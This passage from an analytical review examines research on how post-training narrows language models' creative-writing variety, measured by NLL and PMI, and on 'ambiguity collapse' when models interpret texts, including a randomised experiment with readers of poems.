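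The gap also appears outside fiction. In a further test of eight post-trained models, the NLL ratio was about 3.1 for both amateur stories and student essays, and about 3.3 for news. The difference in PMI was about 25% larger for the stories, which is the main evidence that fiction is a special case.

### Does a model just find its own writing familiar?

The ratio can be high because the model predicts authors' choices badly, so a ratio of 3 doesn't mean that authors are three times as varied as the model. Suppose a model puts rain in 90% of scenes and snow in 10%, while authors do the opposite. Both are equally varied, but the model's average NLL would be 2.08 on the authors' choices and 0.33 on its own, a ratio of more than six.

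To check for this, Sui had a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, score the continuations of four post-trained models. Their NLL ratios fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.02–1.16. The authors' writing was still more surprising than every model's, but only by 2% to 16%. The headline figure of two to four times therefore comes mostly from models scoring their own work.

Sui relies more on PMI because subtracting one probability from another is supposed to cancel the advantage of self-scoring. It can't cancel all of that advantage, because a model writes its continuation from the story. Its own words are therefore especially probable when it scores them with the story, and much less so without it. With the separate scorer, the difference in PMI shrank by 55% to 79%, though it stayed in the same direction for all four models. The separate scorer was also a language model and may share some tendencies with the others,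 so part of the remaining difference could have the same cause.

This check didn't include any base models, so it doesn't show whether the gap between authors and models widens after post-training. The last two columns of the table are better evidence that models become less varied. When a model writes without restrictions, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) it assigns to its own words estimates its entropy, so self-scoring is the right method here. Gemma 3 4B's NLL fell from 1.14 to 0.76 after post-training, as if it had gone from choosing among about 3.1 equally likely words to choosing among 2.1. NLL fell in nine of the 11 families and rose slightly for Llama and Mistral, so post-training usually, but not always, narrows a model's choice of words.

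The study can't show which part of post-training was responsible. Sui partly blames the penalty for moving away from the reference model. But the formula for the two endings suggests the reverse, because a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference model's spread, while differences in reward narrow the model's spread.

### Is surprise the same thing as ambiguity?

Sui connects these measures to the ambiguity that Empson admired and to Eco's open works. But surprise depends on how likely a word was to come next, not on how many things it can mean. "Ruin'd choirs" would be completely predictable to a model that had memorised Sonnet 73, but the phrase would still suggest singers, carved wood and lost monasteries. "Ruin'd spoons" would be far more surprising and suggest much less. An ambiguous sentence also doesn't need unusual words. "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can either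 express a worry or break bad news.

Sui acknowledges that word-level measures can't distinguish fruitful ambiguity from text that is merely improbable. Sui read the most surprising human-written passages and found mostly figurative language, suspense and unusual forms, with few rare words or names to explain the scores, but no independent readers checked this.

Sui also tests whether surprising writing is better. A reward model trained on experts' preferences rated the passages, and its ratings correlated with NLL at an average of 0.07 for authors' continuations and 0.11 for models'. Surprise therefore accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in rated quality. For the authors' sentences in *The New Yorker*, the correlation was 0.02. Sui suggests that these polished stories already have about the right amount of surprise.

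The design may also help explain the low figures. The reward model rated each one-sentence continuation together with the human author's opening, in passages of 150 to 400 words. The opening made up most of each passage, so the last sentence could hardly change the rating much, whoever wrote it. The result is therefore weak evidence either way.

A more direct test would compare readers' interpretations of a story. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, proposes asking models for shaggy-dog stories, which ramble without a point. Other models would then explain the moral of each story, and the more alike their explanations, the worse the storytelling model's score. But the explanations might be alike because the models have similar tendencies, and complete nonsense might score very well. Researchers would also need to run the test on good human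 stories to see how much disagreement is reasonable.

### Can developers and users get the variety back?

The simplest method is to raise a setting called temperature, which makes a model's less likely choices more likely, but this can't easily undo a strong preference. If a temperature of 1.5 applied to whole endings, the woman would still read her brother's letter in about 97% of the stories. Sui tried temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5 on four post-trained models. The NLL gap barely changed for three of them, and it closed for Llama only because the text became incoherent.

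Prompting had a larger effect. In a method called verbalized sampling, the model lists several possible continuations with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Sui tried this with five continuations on two models, and their text became slightly more surprising than the human authors' text. However, about 68% of OLMo 2's replies and 36% of Llama's weren't in a usable format, and nobody rated the quality of the rest. Sui also notes that these results can't be compared directly with the main ones because the prompt was different. This matters for explaining what post-training does, but not for a user who wants a less predictable story.

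Larger models may also lose less variety. Post-training raised OLMo 2's NLL ratio by 38% at 7 billion parameters but by only 8% at 32 billion. The increase was also smaller in the largest versions of OLMo 3 and Gemma 3, though Gemma's was still over 50%. The study didn't include the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show how much variety they have lost.

*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* argues that developers lack the motivation to make models' output more varied, more than they lack the methods. Benchmarks score each text in isolation, so they don't penalise a model for writing the same thing again. The essay cites Suno as a company that did care, because it introduced a better lyrics model after its song generator had been producing monotonous rhyming lyrics. The essay is one writer's opinion of models from about 2024, but its point about isolated scores still applies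 to most of the creative-writing tests described earlier.

### When a model picks the meaning

People can also lose sight of an ambiguity when they ask a model to explain a text. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion people would normally have to decide between them. The definition includes vague terms such as "tall", but excludes words whose context makes one sense clearly correct. The paper lists nine possible harms at three levels.

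| Level | What people may lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The chance to think a question through, learn from it or have a say in the answer | A Khan Academy chatbot gives a single meaning for the green light in *The Great Gatsby* |
| Output | Awareness of other meanings, of borderline cases and of the values behind the answer | An Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts", and a yes or no would hide the fact that the Bible is a borderline case |
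| Ecosystem | A variety of interpretations across society, and the ability to tolerate uncertainty | A model translates an ambiguous phrase into a clear one, and later editions repeat it |

Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT about "landscaping" in an insurance dispute that depended on whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. ChatGPT said that it could, but gave the opposite answer to other prompts. The paper objects that the model's answer can replace a judge's reasons. Many critics would object instead that the model is unreliable, but the paper's objection would apply even if it were consistent, because "landscaping" can mean making land look better, maintaining plants or altering the ground.

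It is fair to expect a judge to give reasons, but a judge can do that after consulting a model, and the court still had to decide the dispute. Other people can criticise Newsom's experiment because he disclosed it. The paper accepts that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, and that this choice matters only when it causes one of the listed harms.

It doesn't measure how often that happens, and some of its examples are weak. In one, the Khan Academy chatbot said the light represented "my yearning for the past", so it was apparently speaking as Gatsby, who could reasonably have a single view of the light.

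The thesis is also hard to test from models' answers alone. The paper cites a study in which several models applied a rule about humanity's benefit and disagreed on 85% of the scenarios. It takes this as a sign that the rule has several defensible readings, but adds that agreement might have been more troubling because it would have created a false consensus. If both agreement and disagreement count as signs of a problem, researchers need to look at what people do after reading the answers.

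### What readers did with AI interpretations of poems

Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, ran a randomised experiment with 400 people in the United States, about half of whom had taken a college humanities course. The participants read three poems, by Linda Pastan, Marilyn Nelson and Langston Hughes. For each poem, they picked out a distinctive word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice and an element of style, and explained the effect of each in two or three sentences.

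One group worked alone, the second saw one interpretation by GPT-4o below each poem, and the third had three, with one visible and the others behind buttons. Two trained graders scored the explanations from 1 to 5, and the readers rated their enjoyment and confidence from 1 to 7.

| AI interpretations | Readers | Quality of explanations | Enjoyment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 141 | 1.65 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
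| One | 115 | 2.52 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Three | 144 | 2.25 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Readers who saw either one or three AI interpretations wrote significantly better explanations than those who worked alone, but only those who saw one also enjoyed the poems more. When Zhi and colleagues split the readers by experience, they found this increase in enjoyment only among people who had not taken a humanities course. Among those who had taken one, seeing three interpretations significantly reduced confidence. One participant called the AI "a threat that I had to do better than", and another felt it had left nothing to add.

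Copying accounts for some of the improvement. Among readers with one interpretation, 15.4% of the responses were identical to the AI's. Without these, the group's average falls from 2.52 to about 2.32, still well above 1.65. The copied responses got the highest marks, but the people who submitted them enjoyed the poems least. Their enjoyment averaged 5.0, compared with 6.1 for people whose responses had little in common with the AI's. This doesn't show that copying spoiled their enjoyment, because people who disliked a poem may have copied to finish sooner.

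Identical responses are the clearest sign in this experiment that readers settled on one interpretation, at least in what they wrote. We don't know whether the other readers moved towards the AI's view, because Zhi and colleagues didn't measure how similar the readers' responses were to one another. Readers said they hadn't used the AI for 54.8% of the poems when they had one interpretation, and for 47.0% when they had three. Even then, their explanations scored higher on average than those of people who had worked alone. They may have learned from the AI without noticing, or better readers may have been more likely to ignore it.

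*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* recommends that models show several interpretations side by side, and the experiment is only weak evidence against this. GPT-4o's three interpretations discussed different features of a poem and weren't necessarily rival accounts of its meaning, so a reader could often have accepted them all. Readers also opened all three for only 45.6% of the poems. And enjoyment matters more to someone reading a poem for pleasure than to a judge in an insurance case. The judge needs to know what else "landscaping" could mean, even if the alternatives make her less confident.
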